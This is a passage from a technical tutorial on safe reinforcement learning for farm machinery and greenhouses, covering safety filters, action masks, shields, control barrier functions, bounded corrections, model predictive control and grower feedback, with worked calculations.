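3. If the prediction stays within the limits, the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a permitted action, usually the one closest to the proposal.
4. The machine carries out the action.
5. The learning algorithm receives the new readings, the reward and a record of the action the machine actually used.

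The record in the last step matters because the program has to decide how to score a proposal that the machine never tried. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two options. The program can penalise the unsafe proposal, or it can credit the proposal with the reward that the corrected action earned. Under the second option, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing open vents on a freezing night, because the data link that proposal to a warm greenhouse. Even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will never propose unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay on after training in both cases.

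When the check corrects an action, crediting the outcome to the action the policy proposed fits PPO better than crediting it to the corrected one. PPO's updates depend on how likely the policy was to draw each action, and the policy didn't draw the corrected action.

### Action masks and rate limits

An action mask is a rule that blocks certain actions in certain states. If the policy network gives action $a$ the score $z_a$, the masked policy chooses it with probability

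$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,e^{z_b}},$$

where $m$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a blocked one. Blocking one of five equally likely actions raises the other four from 20% to 25%. A mask needs no model of the machine, only a rule that someone can write down. But a blocked action also drops out of the learning update, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid it, and removing the mask later would be risky.

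In *Optimizing Navigation And Chemical Application in Precision Agriculture With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Khosravi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use masks on a simulated ground robot that searches a field of 10 by 10 squares for infected plants. The controller first chooses between scouting and a closer inspection, then picks a direction to move in or decides whether to spray. This two-level choice, which they call a conditional action tree, serves as a mask. Hand-written rules block certain moves at the field's edge and moves across the crop rows.

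The rules don't limit the dose, however, so the controller can spray the same square twice. The only penalty for spraying a healthy square is the price of the pesticide. The controller already receives a record of where it has sprayed, so a designer could easily add a rule against repeat doses. The trained controller's yield recovery of 72% to 84% in eight simulated scenarios reflects how well it planned its route and spraying, and is little evidence of what the masks prevented.

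Some masks are permanent. A mobile mast lift raises a worker in a basket, and regulations forbid moving its boom while the machine is driving. Brescia, Maci and colleagues (2023) therefore left the boom out of the controller's actions in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of a Driveable Vertical Mast Lift*.

When the action is a number, the mask becomes a permitted range. Rearranging the dose formula given earlier, a sprayer stays at or below a maximum dose $D_{\max}$ if its flow per nozzle satisfies

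$$q \le \frac{D_{\max}\, v\, w}{600}.$$

For 150 litres per hectare and nozzles 0.5 metres apart, the limit is 1 litre a minute at 8 km/h and 0.5 at 4 km/h. The rule lets the controller explore different speeds without overdosing the crop, provided the valve responds quickly. On a spraying drone, the rule must also account for the flying height, which changes the width $w$.

A rate limit restricts the change from one command to the next:

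$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \le \Delta.$$

It needs only the previous command and an estimate of what the hardware tolerates. It isn't always enough, though. The robot neck described earlier had such a limit, and white noise still endangered its tendons. The designer can smooth the noise as well, for example with

$$\varepsilon_t = \rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve. The noise keeps its overall size $\sigma$, but its typical change per step falls from $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 20% of a joystick's travel and $\rho = 0.95$, that is a fall from 28% to 6%. Because slowly changing noise carries a machine further, it also needs a limit on position.

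Rate limits can delay an emergency correction. With a limit of 5 percentage points per step, the loader's joystick would take 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, to go from full forward to full reverse. The landing manoeuvre depends on that reversal, so a filter's emergency commands should bypass the limit wherever the hardware can withstand it.

### Shields built from formal rules

A hand-written mask can miss actions that are harmless now but make later harm unavoidable. A shield is a filter that a program computes in advance from a formal rule and an abstract model of the system. The program checks for such actions by considering what could happen after each one.

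Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank of 100 litres. Its outflow varies between 0 and 1 litre a second, and its inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also hold each new position for at least three seconds. They write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for sequences of events. The rule for closing the valve is

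$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$

$G$ means "at all times" and each $X$ means "one second later". If the valve is open now and closes in the next second, it has to stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The program then treats control as a game against the environment:

1. It combines the rules and the model into one set of game states, 602 for the tank.
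2. It marks every state that breaks a rule. It then also marks states from which the environment could force a breach whatever the controller did, and repeats this until it finds no more.
3. During learning, the shield permits an action only if every outcome the model allows is an unmarked state.

The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve shut could drain 3 litres. A controller that learned only from penalties would have to overflow the tank to find the upper limit.

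Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rules and block no more than the model requires. A crude model makes a shield stricter than the real machine needs. The tank's shield blocks opening the valve at 95 litres even when water would flow in and out at the same 1 litre a second. Behaviour that contradicts the model is more dangerous, because the method then counts the game as won and the shield permits every action. A burst pipe that drained the tank faster than the model allows could therefore end the protection. On a farm, the software should respond to such a contradiction by raising an alarm and switching to a fixed safe setting.

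Shields also suit valves better than greenhouses. An abstract model of a greenhouse with 50 levels each for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide would have 125,000 combinations before it included the weather.

### A learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, correct continuous commands with a simple model learned from data. Let $c(s)$ be a reading that has to stay below a limit $C$. They assume that its next value depends on the action in a straight line:

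$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

A small neural network supplies $g(s)$, the sensitivity of the reading to each command in the current state. The safety layer looks for the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal $\mu$. Because the model is linear, it can calculate the answer directly:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{c(s) + g^\top \mu - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda\, g.$$

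The numerator is the amount by which the reading would exceed its limit. If there is no excess, $\lambda$ is zero and the layer leaves the proposed action unchanged. Otherwise, the layer shifts the action just far enough to remove the excess, with the largest changes to the commands that affect the reading most. The formula assumes that a permitted action exists and that at most one limit requires a correction at any time.

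Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship, all in enclosed spaces. For each limit they trained a network with ten hidden units, using 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. In ten training runs of each task, the controller with the layer never crossed a boundary. Controllers without the layer collided often, even when the reward penalised getting close to a wall. On the spaceship tasks, only the controller with the layer learned to reach the target, because collisions ended the other controllers' attempts before they could find it.

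The count of zero violations excludes the initial random episodes, many of which could end in a violation. The counts also come from test episodes held between training episodes, although Dalal and colleagues say that the controller broke no limits during training either. On a farm, 1,000 episodes of random actions would be the exploration that the filter is meant to prevent. Ordinary farm records may be a poor substitute for this random data. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action constant throughout each episode, the model fitted its data more accurately, but the resulting safety layer worked less well.

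### Correcting the cold-night action

The earlier greenhouse example illustrates such a correction. It is dark and −5 °C outside, the air inside is 15 °C, and the policy proposes full ventilation (7.5 mm/s) with the heating off. The filter predicts that the air inside would be 2.8 °C after half an hour, well below the 10 °C limit.

With $K = 1.29\,u_{\text{vent}} + 6.1$ for the rate of heat loss, the temperature equation of Liu, Fan and colleagues gives the air temperature after 1,800 seconds as

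$$T = -5 + \frac{u_{\text{heat}}}{K} + \left(20 - \frac{u_{\text{heat}}}{K}\right)e^{-0.06K}.$$

Setting $T$ to 10 gives the least heating that is safe at each vent opening:

$$u_{\text{heat}} = K\,\frac{15 - 20\,e^{-0.06K}}{1 - e^{-0.06K}}.$$

| Ventilation (mm/s) | Least heating (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23 |
| 2 | 67 |
| 4 | 111 |
| 5.8 | 150 |
| 7.5 | 187 (above the 150 maximum) |

The heating must therefore supply at least 23 watts per square metre even with the vents shut, and ventilation can't exceed 5.8 mm/s even with the heating at full power. Outdoor conditions and commands stay fixed during the step, so the temperature moves in only one direction and can't dip below 10 °C partway through.

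The values in the table lie almost on a straight line, so the safety layer's formula can find the permitted action nearest to the proposal. It needs one addition. Dalal and colleagues' model predicts no change when every command is zero, whereas this greenhouse cools by 6 °C in half an hour with everything off. Let $x$ and $y$ be ventilation and heating as fractions of their maximums. With a constant term for the cooling, the limit is $0.15 + 1.1x - y \le 0$, so $g = (1.1, -1)$. The proposal is $(1, 0)$, and

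$$\lambda = \frac{0.15 + 1.1}{1.1^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.566, \qquad (x, y) = (1, 0) - 0.566\,(1.1, -1) \approx (0.38,\, 0.57).$$

The filter opens the vents to 2.8 mm/s and heats at 85 watts per square metre, which keeps the air at just 10 °C.

This action is the closest to the proposed one, but it uses almost four times as much heat as shutting the vents. Shutting them can cause the condensation described earlier, which would begin before the air had cooled to 10 °C. If the designer adds a humidity limit, both limits can require a correction at once, and the formula then no longer applies.

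It can also fail when a command reaches the end of its range. If the house is already at 10 °C and it is −12 °C outside, the formula gives 115 watts of heating and slightly negative ventilation. Ventilation can't be negative, so the software sets the vents to zero, and the air falls to 9.0 °C. With the vents shut, the correct heating was 134 watts.

With the random variation assumed earlier, the filter would change about 64% of the proposals an untrained policy made at 15 °C on such a night. Much of the early data would therefore describe a greenhouse held at the edge of its permitted range, and the controller would learn little about warmer settings.

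### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast the machine may approach the edge. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + G(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}.$$

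Here $u_\pi$ is the command the policy proposes, $f$ describes how the state $x$ changes without any command, and $G$ describes the effect of the commands. The left side of the barrier condition is the rate at which $h$ changes. The machine may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but once it is at the edge, $h$ may not fall any further. The solver accounts for the command ranges and can handle several limits at once, so it would have found the 134-watt answer.

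For a controller that acts in half-hour steps, the condition becomes $h_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_k$. In the greenhouse, $h$ is the temperature minus 10 °C. With $\gamma = 1$, the temperature may fall to the limit in one step, as in the worked correction. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it may lose at most half its margin above the limit, so it must end the step at 12.5 °C or above. This takes 72 watts with the vents shut, instead of 23.

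On hilly fields, the filter also needs the slope and an estimate of the tyres' grip. Suppose a tractor is approaching a ditch, and let $h$ be its distance to the ditch minus a margin of 1 metre. If the filter can set the speed $v$ directly, the condition is $v \le \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, a tractor at 12 km/h starts to slow down 6.7 metres before the margin and brakes at up to 1.7 metres per second squared. On wet grass with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can provide 2.9 on level ground but only 1.2 down a 10° slope, which is less than the filter requires. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.36 lowers the peak braking to 1.2, and the tractor starts to slow 9.3 metres before the margin.

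The continuous formula also assumes that commands can change at every instant, whereas a digital controller holds each one until the next step. Robohub describes a related method, ATACOM, which uses known constraints to build a set of actions that are all safe at the current moment. In simulated air hockey, constraint violations stayed low but couldn't reach zero because the controller worked in discrete steps. Updating the robot's commands more often reduces these violations.

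### Filters on vehicles and lifts

Road boundaries pose a similar problem to field edges. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports tests with an undertrained reinforcement learning policy, which resembles a controller early in exploration. In four simulated traffic scenarios, the policy alone averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per 30-second run. With the filter, there were none. This is strong evidence that a filter can make up for a poor policy, although 20 runs without a collision are still compatible with collisions in up to 14% of runs, at 95% confidence.

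The mast lift, which operators also use in farming, gave a less encouraging result. Besides PPO alone and several constrained learning methods, Brescia and colleagues tested PPO with a filter called the implicit safe set algorithm. It solves

$$\min_a \; \lVert a - a_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi\big(f(s,a)\big) \le \max\big(\phi(s) - \eta,\; 0\big),$$

where $f$ now gives the next state and $\phi$ is a danger score that rises as the lift nears an obstacle. If the score is above zero, the next action has to reduce it by at least $\eta$. The filter finds such actions by testing candidates around the proposal, so it doesn't need $f$ as a formula.

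Only three of the eight methods kept the machine away from obstacles by the end of training, and the filtered controller wasn't one of them. In test runs with 20 obstacles instead of the three used in training, no method always kept to the limit. Constrained policy optimisation did best, and the machine moved slowly under its control when it entered an obstacle zone.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the printed penalty for entering a zone equals the distance from its centre. A lift inside a zone therefore reduces its penalty by driving further in, which could have taught any of the controllers to do so. But the filter should work even with a bad policy, so its danger score may not have suited the lift's dynamics.

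Both of those studies used simulators. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports hardware tests of a learned barrier function on a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles. The filter checked the robot's state 200 times a second. The barrier value briefly turned negative, meaning the robot had left the region the filter was protecting. A spare physical margin prevented a collision while the filter brought the value back above zero. The study describes its evidence as empirical and doesn't claim a formal guarantee.

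None of these tests involved a tractor, an orchard robot or a spraying drone, so the case for using filters on those machines is based on tests of similar vehicles and on calculations.

### How accurate the model has to be

Liu, Fan and colleagues chose the Lagrangian method partly because, they say, barrier functions and shields typically demand "a highly precise analytical model" of the system. Their own greenhouse equation can be used to test this claim.

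If the real house loses heat 20% faster than the model predicts, the correction calculated above leaves the air at 8.6 °C instead of 10 °C, so a filter that makes no allowance for model error fails. A robust filter bases its correction on the worst case within a stated error range. With the vents shut, it would heat at 43 watts per square metre instead of 23, which costs an extra 0.13 cents per square metre for the half-hour. Full heating with the vents shut could hold the air at 10 °C all night even if the house lost heat 64% faster than the model predicts.

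This filter can work with an imprecise model if there is a trustworthy bound on the model's error and enough spare heating to cover it. Dalal and colleagues' ten-unit networks, the tank's simple ranges for inflow and outflow, and the learned barrier on the wheeled robot also count against the claim that a filter needs a precise model. However, a filter with a learned model has no guarantee beyond the conditions in its data.

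The Lagrangian controller also needs a model, because it trained in a simulator built on the same equations. A temperature filter needs the model to predict heat roughly correctly for the next half-hour, whereas the controller's training relies on it for crop growth, humidity and carbon dioxide over 40 days.

The objection is stronger for machines that work close to their physical limits. A filter strict enough to prevent the loader's falls with a raised arm might block every swing-up. The objection is also stronger for plant disease, because growers often have no reliable error bound to give the filter.

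### Delays, blind spots and dead ends

Hydraulic delay can make a filter useless if it predicts only one step ahead. With the loader's 12-step delay, every action leads to the same next state, so the sensitivities in $g$ in the safety layer's formula shrink towards zero. The size of the correction is the predicted excess divided by the length of $g$, so it becomes very large. The filter can avoid this by calculating where the commands already sent will have taken the machine 0.24 seconds from now, then checking the proposed action from there. A tractor at 12 km/h with the same delay would travel another 0.8 metres before it began to slow down, and the filter should add that distance to its margin.

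A filter can't steer around an obstacle that the sensors miss. It can, however, keep the machine slow enough to stop within the distance $r$ that they cover reliably:

$$v\,\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le r,$$

where $\tau$ is the delay and $b$ the available braking. If tall crops limit the view to 3 metres, the wet-grass tractor could drive at up to 12.8 km/h on the level but only 8.7 km/h down the 10° slope. The rule still fails for an animal that the camera sees but doesn't recognise.

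In some states, no permitted action exists. When it is dark and colder than −14.6 °C outside, the lettuce greenhouse can't hold 10 °C even with the vents shut and the heating at full power. At −20 °C outside, air that starts at 15 °C drops below the 10 °C limit in 54 minutes, and preheating the greenhouse to 20 °C only extends this to 86 minutes. The optimisation problem then has no solution, and software that only reports an error could leave the vents where they were. Designers usually let the solver violate the limit at a very high penalty, so that it picks the least harmful action.

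Stopping isn't always a safe fallback either. On the balancing loader, for example, the filter would have to hand control to the landing policy. According to Robohub, safety at each step doesn't ensure safety over a whole run, because moving obstacles can gradually trap a robot. Planning several steps ahead can avoid some of these traps.

Crop damage creates a different difficulty, because a filter needs a quantity that it can measure or calculate before the harm is done. Dose is such a quantity. The program can add up what each patch has received and cap the next application at

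$$u_t \le D_{\max} - D_t.$$

Someone still has to know the right maximum for that crop and growth stage. To control mould, a designer could limit how many hours the leaves stay wet, but that number is only a rough guide to infection.

A camera trained to recognise damage would be a poor replacement for such limits. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that a filter trained on images labelled only as failure or no failure learns little about which actions are safer until the last moment. One learned filter in that study kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag, but also stopped it from lifting the bag. For a sprayer, the warning would come even later, because the leaves still look healthy when the filter has to approve the dose.

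## Keeping the learner close to a trusted controller

Growers often have no reliable limit to give a safety filter for problems such as mould, but they usually have a controller, or a routine of their own, that has produced healthy crops for years. A designer can use that experience without listing every possible harm by letting the learner depart only slightly from the trusted controller.

### Bounded corrections

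The simplest method adds a small learned adjustment to each command of a rule-based controller. With commands on a scale from 0 to 1, the machine receives

$$u_t = \text{clip}\big(u^{\text{rule}}(s_t) + b\,a_t,\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

where $u^{\text{rule}}(s_t)$ is the rule's command in state $s_t$, $a_t$ is the learner's output between −1 and 1, and $b$ is the bound. The clip function cuts off values outside the scale.

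The controllers in *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* can adjust the rule's settings for heating, carbon dioxide, vents, lamps and two screens by at most 0.15. If the rule opens the vents to 40%, the learner can set them between 25% and 55%. All nine controllers trained in the original simulator and all six trained after calibration earned a higher return than the rule, so this narrow band left room for improvement. The band may also explain why the average returns under different rewards were so similar, since every policy had to stay near the same rule.

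The cold night in the lettuce greenhouse shows how much protection such a bound gives. It is −5 °C outside, and a trusted controller holds the air at 15 °C with the vents shut and the heating at 81% of its maximum. The worst correction the bound allows opens the vents to 15% and cuts the heating to 66%. After half an hour the air is at 12.5 °C, compared with 2.8 °C after the worst unrestricted action. If the learner repeated this correction all night, the air would settle at 8.2 °C, below the 10 °C limit but well above freezing. If the trusted controller instead responded to the temperature, calling for full heating whenever the air fell below 13 °C, the same corrections would leave the greenhouse at about 11.9 °C.

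A rate limit doesn't give this protection, because it slows a mistake down but doesn't cap its size as the bound around the rule does. Suppose the learner starts from the same settings and may move each command by 10% of its range every half-hour. If it always moves both the wrong way, the air falls below 10 °C in the third half-hour and reaches freezing after three hours.

The bound holds from the first step of training and needs no model of the greenhouse. But it restricts only the commands, and their effect still depends on the machine and the weather. Exploration near the end of a range also has a one-sided effect. For example, when the rule keeps the vents shut, random corrections can only open them. With the random variation assumed earlier, the vents would be 4.7% open on average, enough to cool the greenhouse from 15 °C to about 13.6 °C.

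The same bound can also allow very different amounts of harm. Suppose a sprayer's rate controller aims for 100 litres per hectare from nozzles half a metre apart, each with a maximum flow of 2 litres a minute. A correction of 0.15 of the maximum flow adds 0.3 litres a minute. At 12 km/h this raises the dose to 130 litres per hectare, but at 6 km/h, where the correct flow is half as large, it raises the dose to 160. A designer can avoid this by limiting the correction to a percentage of the rule's flow. In a greenhouse, the designer could let the learner only increase the heating on frosty nights, never reduce it.

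### Planning with a learned policy as guide

Model predictive control (MPC), which the loader's engineers compared with their learned policies, offers another way to restrain a learner. At each time $t$ it plans $N$ steps ahead by solving

$$\max_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+N-1}} \; \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r(x_k,u_k) + V(x_{t+N})$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,d_k), \quad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max}, \quad |u_k-u_{k-1}|\le\Delta, \quad x_{t+N}\in X_f.$$

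Here $x_k$ is the state of the greenhouse, $u_k$ the commands, $d_k$ the forecast weather and $f$ the model. The reward $r$ is profit minus penalties for leaving the permitted climate. The function $V$ estimates the value of the rest of the season from the plan's final state. Engineers who minimise costs instead of maximising rewards call it the terminal cost. The terminal region $X_f$ is the set of states in which a plan may end.

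Without $V$ and $X_f$, a short plan ignores most of the benefit of growing a crop. Van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* that tomato fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop. In their simulation of one June day, a planner that looked one hour ahead lost 0.4 cents per square metre. When guided by a learned policy, it earned 21.5 cents per square metre using similar amounts of heat and carbon dioxide.

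In control theory, the terminal region often comes with a safety guarantee. The designer chooses a region within the limits in which a trusted controller $\kappa$ can keep the system indefinitely:

$$f(x,\kappa(x),d)\in X_f \quad \text{for every } x\in X_f.$$

If the current plan ends in this region, the controller can extend it by one step with a command from $\kappa$, so a safe plan also exists at the next step. For the lettuce greenhouse's temperature at night, the region could be all states at or above 10 °C, and the trusted controller could shut the vents and heat at full power. The guarantee then holds as long as the outside temperature is at least −14.6 °C and the model is accurate.

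*RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* instead builds the terminal region around states that a learned policy would reach. The researchers used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data, to train the policy on 100 simulated lettuce crops, or about 11 years of growing. They then ran the policy from 1,000 random starting points until harvest and trained a small network to predict the remaining cost from the date and the lettuce's dry weight. The network's prediction served as the terminal cost. To set the terminal region, they extended the previous plan by one step of the policy and allowed a percentage margin around the resulting state.

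With plans of up to about four hours, the combined controller scored higher than MPC alone. With longer plans, the two performed about equally. With the learned terminal cost but no terminal region, the combined controller did no better than MPC. The researchers also tested the controllers on 30 greenhouses whose parameters differed from the model by up to 5% for the whole crop, which is a harder test than redrawing the parameters at every step. The combined controller still scored higher than MPC with short plans. To reduce violations in this test, both planners used a humidity limit of 78% instead of the permitted 80%.

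### Climate limits under uncertainty

In the 2025 study, the planner allowed for wrong parameters only through this stricter humidity limit. van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic model predictive control with reinforcement learning for greenhouse production systems*, include the uncertainty in the plan itself. At every step, their controller draws several possible sets of parameters and simulates the learned policy under each. It then looks for a single series of adjustments $\theta_k$ that gives the best average result:

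$$u_k^{(i)} = \hat u_k^{(i)} + \theta_k.$$

Here $\hat u_k^{(i)}$ is the policy's command at step $k$ under parameter set $i$. Unlike in a bounded correction, the planner corrects the learner, and the adjustment has no bound of its own. A terminal region for each parameter set keeps the end of the plan close to the end of the policy's simulated run.

The method sets hard limits only on the ranges and rates of the commands. It penalises plans that break the limits on temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, because with uncertain parameters there may be no plan that meets those limits in every case. The table compares results for 40-day lettuce crops in euros per square metre, with one-hour plans and parameters drawn from a range 10% wide. Some entries were calculated by subtracting published figures.

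| Controller | Profit | Violation penalty | Profit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 3.905 | 1.323 | 2.582 |
| Planner alone | 3.294 | 1.029 | 2.265 |
| Planner guided by policy | 3.641 | 1.094 | 2.547 |

Adding the planner to the learned policy cut the violation penalty by 17% and profit by 7%. Yet the planner alone had the fewest violations, and removing the terminal region from the combined controller slightly reduced its penalty. Staying close to the learned policy therefore increased the controller's profit but did not make it safer.

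The combined controller's penalty of 1.094 is what it would incur if humidity stayed 0.8 points above the limit throughout the crop, or if the temperature spent 182 degree-hours below 10 °C. Humidity is the more likely cause because it fluctuated around its 80% limit in the simulations. Liu, Fan and colleagues used the same penalty weights, and their controller with a violation budget had a penalty of 0.698. The comparison is rough because their parameters varied only half as much.

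Lengthening the combined controller's plans to four hours raised its profit minus penalty to about 2.85. The planner alone needed six-hour plans to match this. On average, the combined controller took 1.10 seconds to calculate each step and the planner took 3.24. Both times are negligible when a step lasts half an hour, so the saving matters mainly for larger models.

The tomato study uses such a model, with 27 state variables instead of four and a new decision every five minutes. The solver could only approximate the best plan, and its answer was sometimes worse than the policy's own actions. Van Laatum and colleagues therefore had the controller predict the score of both options over the next hour and carry out the first command of the better one. Without this check, the score on their June test day fell by 12% and the violation penalty rose from 0.021 to 0.041.

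In a further test on 25 days not used to train the policy, the combined controller beat both the policy and the planner every day. Its average gain over the policy was 4.8 cents per square metre a day, about half from higher profit and half from fewer violations. That is a 54% improvement, but the policy's own score was only about 9 cents.

These results provide little evidence about unusual weather, because all 25 days fell between 31 March and 1 June, almost exactly the season covered in training. The controller also had perfect forecasts and planned with the same model that simulated the greenhouse. Each test lasted one day, too short for the fruit to develop.

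A terminal region based on a learned policy can even make a plan less safe. In the tomato study, each state variable must end the hour near the value the policy would reach, with a margin of 5% of that variable's daily average. For air that averages 20 °C, the margin is 1 °C. If a badly trained policy would let the air cool to 8 °C, every plan has to end between 7 and 9 °C. The solver must respect this region but may break the 10 °C climate limit for a penalty, so it has to plan for a cold greenhouse even if there is heating to spare. Comparing the plan with the policy's actions wouldn't help, because both end too cold.

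A designer could remove all states outside the permitted climate from the region and use a trusted backup if no states remain. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* also suggests using a rule-based controller written by experts as the guide, which would bring the method closer to bounded corrections. In all three studies, though, the guide was a policy already trained in a simulator, so the results can't show whether a planner would protect a crop from a policy that is still learning.

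### Advice from growers

A grower can also guide the learner directly during training. Xiao, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Grower-in-the-Loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Climate Control*, tested this in a simulated lettuce greenhouse. Once an hour, the controller raises, lowers or keeps each of three settings (temperature, carbon dioxide and ventilation), which gives 27 possible actions. A program simulated the growers' input, using climate targets calculated in advance.

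The input can enter the learning process in three ways:

- Reward shaping adds the grower's feedback to the reward: $r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta F(s,a)$. The feedback is +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, and a neural network $F$ learns to predict it.
- Control sharing replaces the learner's action, with probability $\beta$, by the action that $F$ rates highest.
- Policy shaping uses advice on which actions to take. With probability $\beta$, the controller draws its action from a combination of its own policy and the grower's advice:

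$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{grower}}(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{agent}}(a'\mid s)\,\pi_{\text{grower}}(a'\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the learner would raise the temperature setting with probability 0.2, keep it with 0.5 and lower it with 0.3. On a cold night, the grower recommends probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The combined distribution never lowers the setting, but with $\beta=0.2$ the controller uses it only a fifth of the time, so the chance of lowering the setting falls only from 30% to 24%. The grower's advice could rule out an action only if the controller used the combined distribution at every step, which would turn the advice into an action mask. In the experiments, $\beta$ fell to zero after four-fifths of the training, so the grower had no influence on the last fifth.

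The simulated growers gave imperfect input because they aimed for the fastest immediate growth and ignored the cost of heat and carbon dioxide. A controller trained on their feedback alone earned just 0.71 guilders per square metre, compared with 1.91 for one trained on the ordinary reward. Combining the input with the ordinary reward gave these results:

| Method | Starting $\beta$ | Return (guilders per m²) | Change |
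|---|---|---|---|
| No grower input | – | 1.91 | – |
| Policy shaping, precise targets | 0.2 | 2.07 | +8.4% |
| Policy shaping, permitted ranges | 0.1 | 1.97 | +3.1% |
| Control sharing | 0.05 | 2.04 | +6.8% |
| Reward shaping | 0.2 | 1.73 | −9.4% |

Reward shaping did worst because it builds the grower's mistake into the goal. With the other methods, the grower's input changes which actions the controller tries, but the controller still evaluates them by the ordinary reward. Xiao and colleagues trained each version 15 times, so the results depend less on luck. But they chose the $\beta$ that scored best in the test itself, which probably inflated the gains somewhat, and reward shaping lost money even with this advantage.

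The experiment covers only mild mistakes. No simulated grower recommended opening the vents in a frost, for example, and the results concern profit and resource use, not crop damage. Real growers may also put crop health ahead of profit. Xiao and colleagues treat this preference as a bias because their controller is meant to maximise profit, but it could be useful in a controller meant to avoid losing crops.

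Real growers would also have little time to answer questions. The network that predicts their input reduces the number of questions, and Xiao and colleagues tried training it with answers for only some of the steps. With fewer answers, its predictions of feedback became much worse, but its predictions of advice worsened less, especially when the program selected the steps with the largest predicted errors. Even one answer for every eight steps would require 50,000 answers during training, or 139 hours of a grower's time at ten seconds each.

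### How tight the limit should be

The policy shaping experiments also showed a drawback of following the trusted controller too closely. With a starting $\beta$ of 0.5, the learner earned more early in training than with lower values, but it did worse in the test after training. A grower might still reasonably accept a slightly worse final policy in exchange for fewer poor harvests at the start, since the early returns on a real farm come from real crops.

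A simple model gives an idea of how much a bounded correction gives up. Suppose the best command differs from the rule's by $D$, and the loss of profit grows with the square of the distance from the best command. With a bound $b$ smaller than $D$, the learner can achieve this share of the possible improvement:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{b}{D}\right)^2.$$

If $D$ is 0.4, a bound of 0.15 allows 61% of the improvement and a bound of 0.3 allows 94%. But on the cold night, the worst corrections would leave the greenhouse at 3.6 °C under the wider bound, compared with 8.2 °C under the narrower one. Small departures from the rule bring most of the profit, and widening the bound further adds less profit and more danger.

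This favours tight bounds only if profit rises steadily on the way to the better policy, and sometimes it doesn't. A grower might save money by closing the screens and running the lamps at night, when electricity is cheap, but lose money by doing only a little of either. A learner with a tight bound would find that small changes reduce its return, so it would stay with the rule.

The trusted controller can be dangerous in weather that its designers didn't expect. Suppose a rule opens the vents to 50% and runs the heating at 60% when humidity is high. This works on mild nights, but at −5 °C outside it would cool the lettuce greenhouse to 3.2 °C. With a bound of 0.15, the learner can at best reduce the vents to 35% and raise the heating to 75%, which gives 6.9 °C. An unrestricted learner could shut the vents and keep the crop at 15 °C.

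A bound therefore needs a safety filter, or a person who can take over, for cases when the rule is wrong. The filter has to act after the bound. Otherwise, the filter would shut the vents and the bound would reopen them to 35%.

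## Testing new settings step by step on the real machine

A trusted controller usually has a few settings, such as a target speed or temperature, that a grower could tune for a particular farm. Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes these settings on the real machine in a small number of trials. It starts from a setting that the operator knows is safe and uses the trial results to predict the results of untried settings. It then tries only settings whose pessimistic predictions stay within the safety limits. The method typically adjusts two or three numbers, whereas a reinforcement learner may adjust thousands of network weights. It treats a whole run of the machine as one measurement and can't correct single commands during the run, so the machine still needs its safety filter.

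### Predicting a result before trying it

Let $a$ be a setting and $g(a)$ its safety margin, the amount by which the result stays inside the limit. A setting is safe if its margin is zero or more. The operator can measure a setting's margin only by testing it, and the measurement has some error.

A Gaussian process estimates the rest of the curve. It treats the margins at any group of settings as draws from a joint bell curve in which neighbouring settings have similar margins. A function called the kernel specifies how similar. A common choice is

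$$k(a,a') = \kappa^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-a')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the typical size of the margin and $\ell$, the length scale, is the distance over which the margin can change substantially. After $n$ tests with measured margins $y$, the predicted margin $\mu_n$ and its standard deviation $s_n$ at an untested setting are

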